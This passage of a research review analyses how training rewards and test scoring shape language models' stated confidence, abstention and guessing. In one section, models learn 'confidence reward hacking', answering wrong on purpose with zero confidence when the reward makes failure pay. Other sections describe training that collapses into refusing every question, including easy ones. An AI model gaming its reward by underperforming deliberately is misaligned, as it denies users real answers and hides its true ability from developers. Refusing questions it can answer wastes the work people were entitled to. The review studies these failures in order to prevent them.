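| Brier-log hybrid | 0.40 / 0.11 | 1 | −3 | 5 | 18 |

Overconfidence falls steeply as the penalty for it rises from 0 to 0.08. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of two rewards, because the runs for each model and dataset share their starting point, prompts and algorithm. If all rewards involving confidence had the same general effect, such as making the model more cautious, overconfidence would not have fallen in steps as the penalty rose.

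The pattern is much weaker for penalties above about 0.1. The stricter of two neighbouring rewards often produces more overconfidence, and Qwen3-4B was slightly more overconfident under the strictest reward than under the RLCR one. Tan and colleagues describe a general trend towards less overconfidence across the whole series, but most of the decrease occurs among the more tolerant rewards.

The theory predicts a levelling-off. All the rewards below the top row have the same optimum, the honest probability, so a model that learned perfectly would state the same confidence under each. The difference between the penalties for overstating and understating matters only if training stops short of the optimum or the model can't estimate its chances well.

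The researchers report one exception, Qwen3-4B trained on DeepMath. Its overconfidence fell from 45 points under the correctness-only reward to 10 under Overconfidence-1000, but rose to 19 under Overconfidence-4, when it should have fallen again. They attribute this to the many responses that broke the required format, which affected accuracy. The figures support that explanation. Across the three rewards, average stated confidence fell as predicted, from 91% to 81% to 80%, but accuracy went from 45% to 71% to 61%, and its drop under Overconfidence-4 outweighed the small fall in confidence.

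Lee and Lee tried to reduce the overconfidence that remains after RLCR by asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning, separately from its confidence in its answer. Their reward also penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 elsewhere.

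They credit the information in the reasoning confidence, but the reward itself favours understating confidence. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the model earns the most reward on average by stating 40% confidence. Pushing a model that is still overconfident to state lower confidence will make it look better calibrated, whether or not it has learned anything from examining its reasoning.

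### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

The balance between the two parts of RLCR's reward is important. Suppose a developer who cares more about calibration doubles the Brier term. A correct answer then earns 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses 2*q*². Honest confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, but the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

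which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0.

For a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right, the rewards compare as follows:

| Response | RLCR reward | Brier term doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 30% confidence | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

The model gets a higher expected reward by trying under RLCR, but by failing on purpose under the doubled version. Tan and colleagues call such deliberate failure confidence reward hacking. They prove that the combined reward prevents it only if the weight on the Brier term is no more than 1, which is the weight RLCR uses. The logarithmic score never completely prevents it, because its penalties are unbounded. With a weight of 1, deliberate failure gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance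 of success is below about 65%.

The incentive changed the models' behavior. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on HotpotQA questions, grouped by how many of the two necessary paragraphs were missing, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on the hardest group.

| Reward | None missing | One missing | Both missing | ECE, both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.74 |
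| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.14 |
| Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.05 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 |

Relative to the correctness-only reward, doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easiest questions and by more than half on the hardest. The formula predicts larger losses on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. Yet this reward produced the best calibration as measured by ECE. Ranking these rewards by ECE alone would reverse their order of usefulness, so a fall in ECE after training means little unless accuracy is also reported, preferably by difficulty.

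On other datasets, doubling the Brier term either reduced accuracy much more or barely changed it. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from about 42% to almost zero. On the hardest third of Big-Math, it was 31.9%, against 32.3% under the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but their results suggest one. When the Brier term counts double, the average reward for answering honestly is the accuracy minus twice the Brier score. The results of the RLCR-trained models put this at about 0.36 on Big-Math, 0.01 on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and −0.04 on DeepMath. Giving up on every question earns zero, which is better than answering honestly only on DeepMath, the one dataset where the model gave up altogether.

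That can't be the full explanation, since honest answers on the hardest third of Big-Math would also have earned less than zero, and the model kept trying. To avoid that loss, it would have had to learn to fail on those problems while still attempting the easier ones. Damani and colleagues also found that an incentive to fail does not always produce failure. They trained a model on a toy task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. When rewarded for correctness plus the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. With the same reward on HotpotQA, their 7-billion-parameter model still reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% under RLCR. They suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

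Some of the deliberate errors in Tan and colleagues' experiments were abstentions that the checker marked wrong, such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The doubled reward is 0 for these responses and positive for an honest answer only if *p* is above one half, so it has the same answer threshold as a ternary reward with an error penalty of 1. A developer might want a model to abstain below that threshold. But gibberish gets the same reward as "Unknown", so the reward doesn't train the model to indicate to the user that it has declined to answer.

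### Scoring only the confidence

A developer can also avoid the problem by preventing the confidence reward from changing the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on the logarithmic score alone, clipped to keep penalties finite. According to Damani and colleagues, the paper showed that applying the reward only to the part of the response that states confidence can preserve accuracy.

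Researchers used the Brier score to reward accurate confidence, starting from their model trained with a binary reward. When the score alone determined the reward for the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When training adjusted only the written analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08.

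This shows that further training can correct a model's stated confidence after training on a binary reward, without changing how well it answers. But AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, so the model's confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that training on the binary reward may have made the model a poor starting point for further learning, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other when they happen together.

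## Can the training algorithm change the result when the reward stays the same?

If honest probabilities earn the highest reward, training that maximises the reward should produce them. Standard GRPO does not exactly maximise the reward, because it divides the weights in each group by the standard deviation of that group's rewards. This division can change which behaviour training reinforces.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this by keeping the reward fixed and changing the algorithm. Their models predicted the probability that an event would happen, and the reward was the logarithmic score of that prediction. They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, PPO, and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group and also omits that division.

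The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" outcomes, so the right probabilities were known. For each category, the "model" was just a set of adjustable preferences over the 99 predictions from 1% to 99%. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The outcomes came from laboratory data, and the test covered genes that were not in the training data.

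| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO learned to predict 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. This did not lower accuracy, because the predictions were still on the correct side of 50%.

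The gene comparison may exaggerate the difference between standard GRPO and the other three algorithms. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models at the training step where the other three did best on validation data. Standard GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall well before then, so an earlier checkpoint of that model might have been better calibrated. Still, further training with standard GRPO made calibration worse, which should not happen when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

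### How the division favours exaggeration

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the predictions in a group are 70%, the honest value, and half are 90%. All of them are scored against the same outcome. The table shows the weight that training gives to the 90% predictions.

| Weight on the 90% predictions | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
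| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If it happens, a prediction of 90% scores slightly better than one of 70%, but if it doesn't, 90% scores much worse. Before the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within the group, the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so training discourages exaggeration. But the rewards differ more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the loss more than the gain. The two end up about the same size, and training then favors the 90% predictions because they score better 70% of the time.

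In a large group, the division has roughly the same effect as replacing the true probability *p* with

$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0},$$

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and σ₀ is the standard deviation when it does not. In the example, σ₁ is 0.13 and σ₀ is 0.55, so training treats a 70% event as a 91% event.

The distortion also reinforces itself. While predictions are spread evenly over the scale, the two standard deviations are equal and dividing by them causes no distortion. Once the predictions gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁ and training starts to favour exaggeration, which moves the predictions higher and widens the difference between σ₀ and σ₁. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score would produce a similar bias, but they trained models only on the logarithmic score.

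Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, tested both scores on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model searched news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. After training on the logarithmic score, the Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two trained models.

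Training on the Brier score gave a similar gap, 0.763 against 0.673, but about half of it came from unusable forecasts. The run with the division produced 121 of these, and the run without it produced 3. Ye and colleagues also prove that with more than two outcomes the division can flatten a forecast instead of sharpening it, so the overconfidence in their runs is not the only possible result.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) explains that the division is common because it makes training less sensitive to the scale of the reward and gives a less noisy signal. In question answering, it does less harm when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because GRPO divides all their rewards by the same number and the errors lose no weight relative to the correct answers. The problem should return when every response gives the same answer, because then they are all right or all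 wrong. Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained with RLCR, so their results do not show that the same reward would work as well under standard GRPO.

### How an error penalty can silence a model

Rewards for abstention can fail in a different way. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies training with an error penalty λ. With λ = 4.5, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.82. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions, the easy ones, and a 20% chance on the other half, the hard ones. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

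Training may not find that policy, because it changes the model in small steps and the same parameters affect how likely the model is to answer both easy and hard questions. At the start, the losses on hard questions far exceed the gains on easy ones, so the updates make the model less likely to answer in general. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds of question apart well, it stops answering the easy ones too.

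The model then has trouble starting to answer again. If *a* is the probability that it answers, the reward's effect on its willingness to answer is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also pulls it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time as the reward's effect. Meanwhile, the average reward in the example has risen from about −1.5 to 0, and a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

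This collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. In the example, the model's overall accuracy is 55%, so a penalty of 1 would not cause the collapse. The questions must also share parameters. If each question had its own adjustable probability of being answered, training would approach the correct threshold.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mix of trivia questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused the collapse.

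On 500 held-out easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In control runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

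A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. By step 8,000 it was answering most of the easy questions, and by the end the median probability was back to 1. A researcher who stopped the run at step 5,000 would have concluded that the penalty makes the model refuse.

### How the threshold moves from 0.82 to 0.5

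Dividing by the standard deviation adds a separate problem once a model rarely answers. Consider a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is correct, its reward is 1 and its weight is √7, or about +2.65. If it is wrong, its reward is −4.5 and its weight is about −2.65. A wrong answer would get the same weight with a penalty of 1 or 100, because the lone answer determines both the standard deviation and the difference from the average.

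Training therefore encourages these rare answers whenever they are right more than half the time, although the written reward favors answering only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is 0.82. On a question the model has a 70% chance of getting right, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the written reward, but its average weight in training is 2.65 × (0.7 − 0.3), or +1.06.

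This happens only when the model answers less often than about once per group. If it answers more often, groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again, and training pushes the answer rate back down. According to Che and colleagues' analysis, the answer rate for questions between the two thresholds should settle near one in *G*, where *G* is the number of responses in a group, so the model would guess on such questions only occasionally. They confirmed that the size of the penalty stops mattering by exact calculation and by training a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a frozen model. They did not test this in their full language-model runs, which used RLOO.

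Wei and colleagues' successful ternary reward is consistent with this analysis. Its penalty of 1 already puts the threshold at one half, so the division leaves it unchanged.

To fix this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence, so every response earns an informative score. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with a larger reward for correctness. The developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use, much as Wu and colleagues did with their outside rule. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But a small trained component read the confidence from the model's internal activations, and having the model write out its confidence poses a separate difficulty.

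### The same reward with a different batch size

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed a collapse under standard GRPO. They trained two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, using a binary reward, a fixed ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1, and their own method, KARL. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
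|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, the binary reward eliminated abstention, even in Qwen, which had declined almost a third of the questions beforehand.

The ternary reward's outcome depended on the batch size, the number of questions in each training step. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, which made all its rewards equal, so learning stopped. With larger batches, the number of correct answers also fell early in training, but less severely.

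Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. In such a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the rewards. For example, with six wrong answers worth 0 and two abstentions, each abstention gets a weight of about +1.7 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. If Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also divided by the standard deviation, this could explain why a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led a model in their experiment to refuse 99.9% of questions.

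KARL rewards abstention only when no response in the group is correct, and otherwise treats it as an error. Gao and colleagues consider the ternary runs overcautious by comparison. When scored with the ternary reward, however, KARL did better than the ternary runs for Llama (26.0 points per 100 questions against 23.4) and worse for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). Qwen got only 37% of the questions right when it answered all of them, so mostly abstaining scores fairly well under that reward.

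### Rewarding a response that the model never gives

KARL normally trains in two stages. The first uses a binary reward on half the data, and the second uses KARL's own reward on all the data. Gao and colleagues tried using the binary reward for the whole first stage. Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions to reinforce, much as with Granite on the MATH problems. Llama finished with 55.5% correct answers, 44.5% wrong ones and no abstentions, although abstaining would have earned the maximum reward on every question that the whole group got wrong.

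Stated confidence has the same exploration problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence was mostly high even for wrong answers.

The effect of the reward on a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model states that value. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states "95%" in 98% of its responses and "30%" in the other 2%. The Brier score strongly favours the honest value, 30%. But about 85% of groups of eight responses will not include it, and the average push towards it is about 13 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often.

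Even when the model states a low confidence, the signal is noisy. Fan and colleagues point out that standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight. If other responses in the group are correct, a wrong answer with an honestly stated confidence of 30% can get a negative weight, and training then makes both the answer and the stated confidence less likely. Training reduces the probability of a wrong answer with 95% confidence even more, so it pushes stated confidence in the right direction on average, but the effect takes many samples to show.

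When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward, the model kept using only a few confidence values. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, however, AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after it, so the narrow range of values limited learning but did not prevent it.

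To widen the range, they first fine-tuned the model on its own responses, with new confidence values attached. Each value was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and either 1, if that response was correct, or 0, if it was wrong. They used equal numbers of examples for each value. They then ran reinforcement learning with the same reward and algorithm as before.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
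|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning first also improved calibration and AUROC with four other confidence rewards, so the starting model affects how well a given reward works. But the fine-tuning taught accurate confidence as well as varied confidence, and it alone cut ECE by more than half on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the final improvement came from better exploration.

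Another option is to change the reward. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds an optional term that keeps stated confidence away from the ends of the scale. If the term is strong enough, it will also discourage the model from stating 99% confidence when that is its honest estimate.

### Controls for the algorithm

The written reward sets how many points each response earns, but the incentive in training also depends on how the algorithm turns those points into weights and on which responses the model samples. An experiment that changes only the written reward can therefore mislead. If a model becomes overconfident under a proper scoring rule, the cause may be the algorithm's division by the standard deviation. If it starts refusing every question under an error penalty, refusal may not have been the best policy, and the model may still have been able to recognise the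 questions it knew.

Null results are also hard to interpret. The second stage of the KARL run that began with only the binary reward would, on its own, suggest that rewarding abstention has no effect on guessing, but the model never received that reward. Researchers can check for this by reporting how often the model abstains or states low confidence during training, and by repeating the run from a model that already does so occasionally. For positive results, the most useful control is Bereket and Leskovec's, which keeps the reward, data and starting model the same and trains again without the division.

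## What happens when only the scoring of a test changes?

Retraining a model under a new reward also exposes it to the quirks of the training algorithm. Changing only how a test is scored doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still alter behaviour in two ways. The model may answer differently at once if the question states the scoring rule, and over months developers may train and release models that do well under the new rule. An experimenter can test the first effect by giving a fixed model the same questions with different scoring rules. The evidence for the second effect consists of trends in published scores, which are much harder to interpret.

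### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested the first effect in their 2026 *Nature* article. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without mentioning scoring and then with a scoring rule added to each question. Under these rules, the credit for abstaining was equivalent to an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 0, 50%, 75% or 90%, respectively.

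With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. These negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

GPT-5-mini reacted far more strongly to a rule with no penalty. Without a stated rule, it declined 63.2% of the questions. When a short instruction said that only correct answers earned credit and asked for a best guess, it declined 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when no rule was stated, so its abstentions had been selective. It also overtook o4-mini, which had been more accurate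 when no rule was stated but got 20.2% right under this one.

### Why a consistency check can lower a score

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce wrong answers. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the questions stated no rule. The last two percentages in each cell follow from the published scores.

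| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its correct answers by 7. Ordinary accuracy reflects only the drop in correct answers, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it for all four models.

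The next table gives average scores without and then with the check.

| Model | No penalty, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
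| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check compares two answers from the model and has it abstain if they disagree. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the scoring rule, because the penalty makes abstaining worthwhile. Stating the rule matters most when there is no penalty, because it allowed the researchers to change the check so that the model picked the better answer instead of abstaining. Accuracy then rose slightly. A developer therefore has no reason to reject the check when the rules are stated. This supports the researchers' proposal to write scoring rules into tests, but it doesn't show that existing tests caused models to guess.

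The table also shows that stating the penalty of 1 without using the check raised scores by 0.03 to 0.20. Using the check without stating the penalty raised them by 0.07 to 0.23, and it helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 much more than stating the penalty did. Disagreement between two answers is a sign of likely error, and these models did not make full use of it when they were only told the penalty.

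### Confidence that barely affects the decision

A model that answers too often under a high penalty may be overestimating its chance of being right, or it may be ignoring the penalty. Telling these apart requires recording the model's confidence as well as its decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded both for ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with stated penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty changed, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

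The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, withholding an answer whenever the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table shows the scores of four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are scaled to make different penalties comparable, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0.

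| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano's losses came almost entirely from answering when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering. Qwen3-Next-Think would have avoided about half its losses by following its stated confidence, and the rest came from stated confidence that was far too high.

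At high penalties, the gains from the outside rule are weak evidence that the models' confidence is useful, though Wang and colleagues take them as confirmation. All ten models still scored below zero with the rule, so never answering would have been better, and much of the gain could have come from answering less. Expected calibration error on HLE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The rule also helped at lower penalties and on easier tests, where never answering is a less attractive alternative.

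They also fault the models for stating the same confidence whatever the penalty, but this is correct, since the penalty doesn't change the probability that an answer is right. The models failed in deciding whether to answer, even when the prompt told them to base that decision on their confidence.

### Getting a larger response from a prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, announces payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess, which showed the answer it had withheld.

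The researchers tested the I-CALM prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure topics. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 47% of those right. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 64.5% of those right. Its best guesses on the questions it had declined were right only about 20% of the time, so it mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers varied the parts of the prompt, announcing a reward for abstaining had the strongest effect, while asking the models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

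Under the announced payoffs, answering earned more than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 70%, and GPT-5 mini's answers were right less often than that. It averaged 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it averaged 0.45, because it answered only 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right. The same instruction made the much smaller Llama-3-8B answer just 0.2% of the questions.

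### A trained habit or a calculation?

A model that calculated whether to answer would decline more questions as the penalty rose, and its remaining answers would be right at least as often as the threshold requires. The models in these experiments only sometimes declined more questions, and at high penalties their answers usually fell short of the required accuracy. Their behaviour looks more like a trained habit of answering, which instructions can weaken or strengthen but which responds only loosely to the size of the penalty. For example, an instruction to guess nearly eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA, while large changes in the stated penalty barely affected the model on HLE, though the difference in questions may account for some of that contrast. Training on stated penalties hasn't reliably produced this calculation either, as the experiments with Qwen models showed.

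Wang and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the confidence a model states may not be the estimate behind its decision. A model that states 67% but in some sense "acts on" 99% would be calculating correctly from a bad estimate. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, but it is hard to see why such an estimate would leave abstention almost unchanged between a penalty of 0.1 and one of 100, since the model's estimates for some questions should fall between the confidence thresholds for answering at those two penalties.

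The incentive explanation predicts that a model trained without error penalties will have a habit of answering. Kalai and colleagues describe language models as "always in exam mode", although GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate is an exception. But imitating people who always answer would produce the same habit. These experiments show how a finished model uses a scoring rule, and they can't show which stage of training taught it to answer.

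### When a public test penalises wrong answers

The effect on developers depends on which tests they try to do well on. Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, and nearly all of them use binary grading. The one exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even this scale may encourage guessing, because a response that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

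AA-Omniscience, which has about 6,000 expert-level questions in six fields, is scored differently. Each correct answer adds a point to the net score, each wrong answer subtracts one, and abstentions have no effect. The scale runs from −100 to 100. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three models were at least as likely to give a correct answer as a wrong one, and all the others would have scored higher by never answering.

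The test's hallucination rate needs more careful reading than the net score because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model can have a very low rate while knowing very little. Before the October 2026 revision, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The model with the best net score can also have a high rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which means it gets 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, since those 12 points are out of the 21 it doesn't get right.

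Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

We can roughly work out earlier hallucination rates from accuracy and net scores. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' accuracy ranking with 57%. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, its net score was 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore got 37% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of 86%. The other two models were at most 56% accurate, which limits how high their rates could have been.

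| Developer | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: at most about 68% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: at most about 52% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

OpenAI's rate did not fall steadily. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was also 4 points more accurate. Google's rates have fallen a lot since The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro led the test mainly because of its accuracy. The spring figure for Anthropic is too imprecise to show whether its rate fell.

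### Why the trend does not isolate the scoring

The falls may have had causes other than the new public test that punished guessing. Each new model also had new training data, new training methods and probably new rewards, and its developer may have been responding to customers or to research on hallucination. All the developers faced the new test at the same time, so there is no comparison group that was still judged only on accuracy. They also continued to compete on tests that reward guessing. The three companies' rates in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%, even though the same test was available to all of them.

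The rate can also change without any change in scoring or training. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. Greater knowledge can raise the rate too. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 50%. If the next version knows the answers to 20 of the declined questions, it will get 60 right and 30 wrong, and decline 10. Its rate will be 75%, even though it makes no more errors.

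The October revision, which removed easy questions, came between OpenAI's September and November results. It probably explains little of the rise from 51% to 59%, because removing a question that a model answers correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate.

### A scoring change in a human exam

A change to Chile's university entrance exam is a better example of isolating the effect of scoring. The exam deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until the authorities abolished the penalty. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, compared results before and after the change. Women had skipped more questions than men, and the reform reduced that gap by 70%. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students.

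The new rule applied to everyone who sat the exam from the same date, and men served as a comparison group for women. An easier exam or a better-prepared year group could have changed how many questions students skipped, but would be less likely to change the gap between men and women by so much. AI benchmarks have neither a shared start date nor a comparison group. Students also knew the rule when they sat the exam, so they were reacting more like a model told about a penalty than like a developer choosing what to train.

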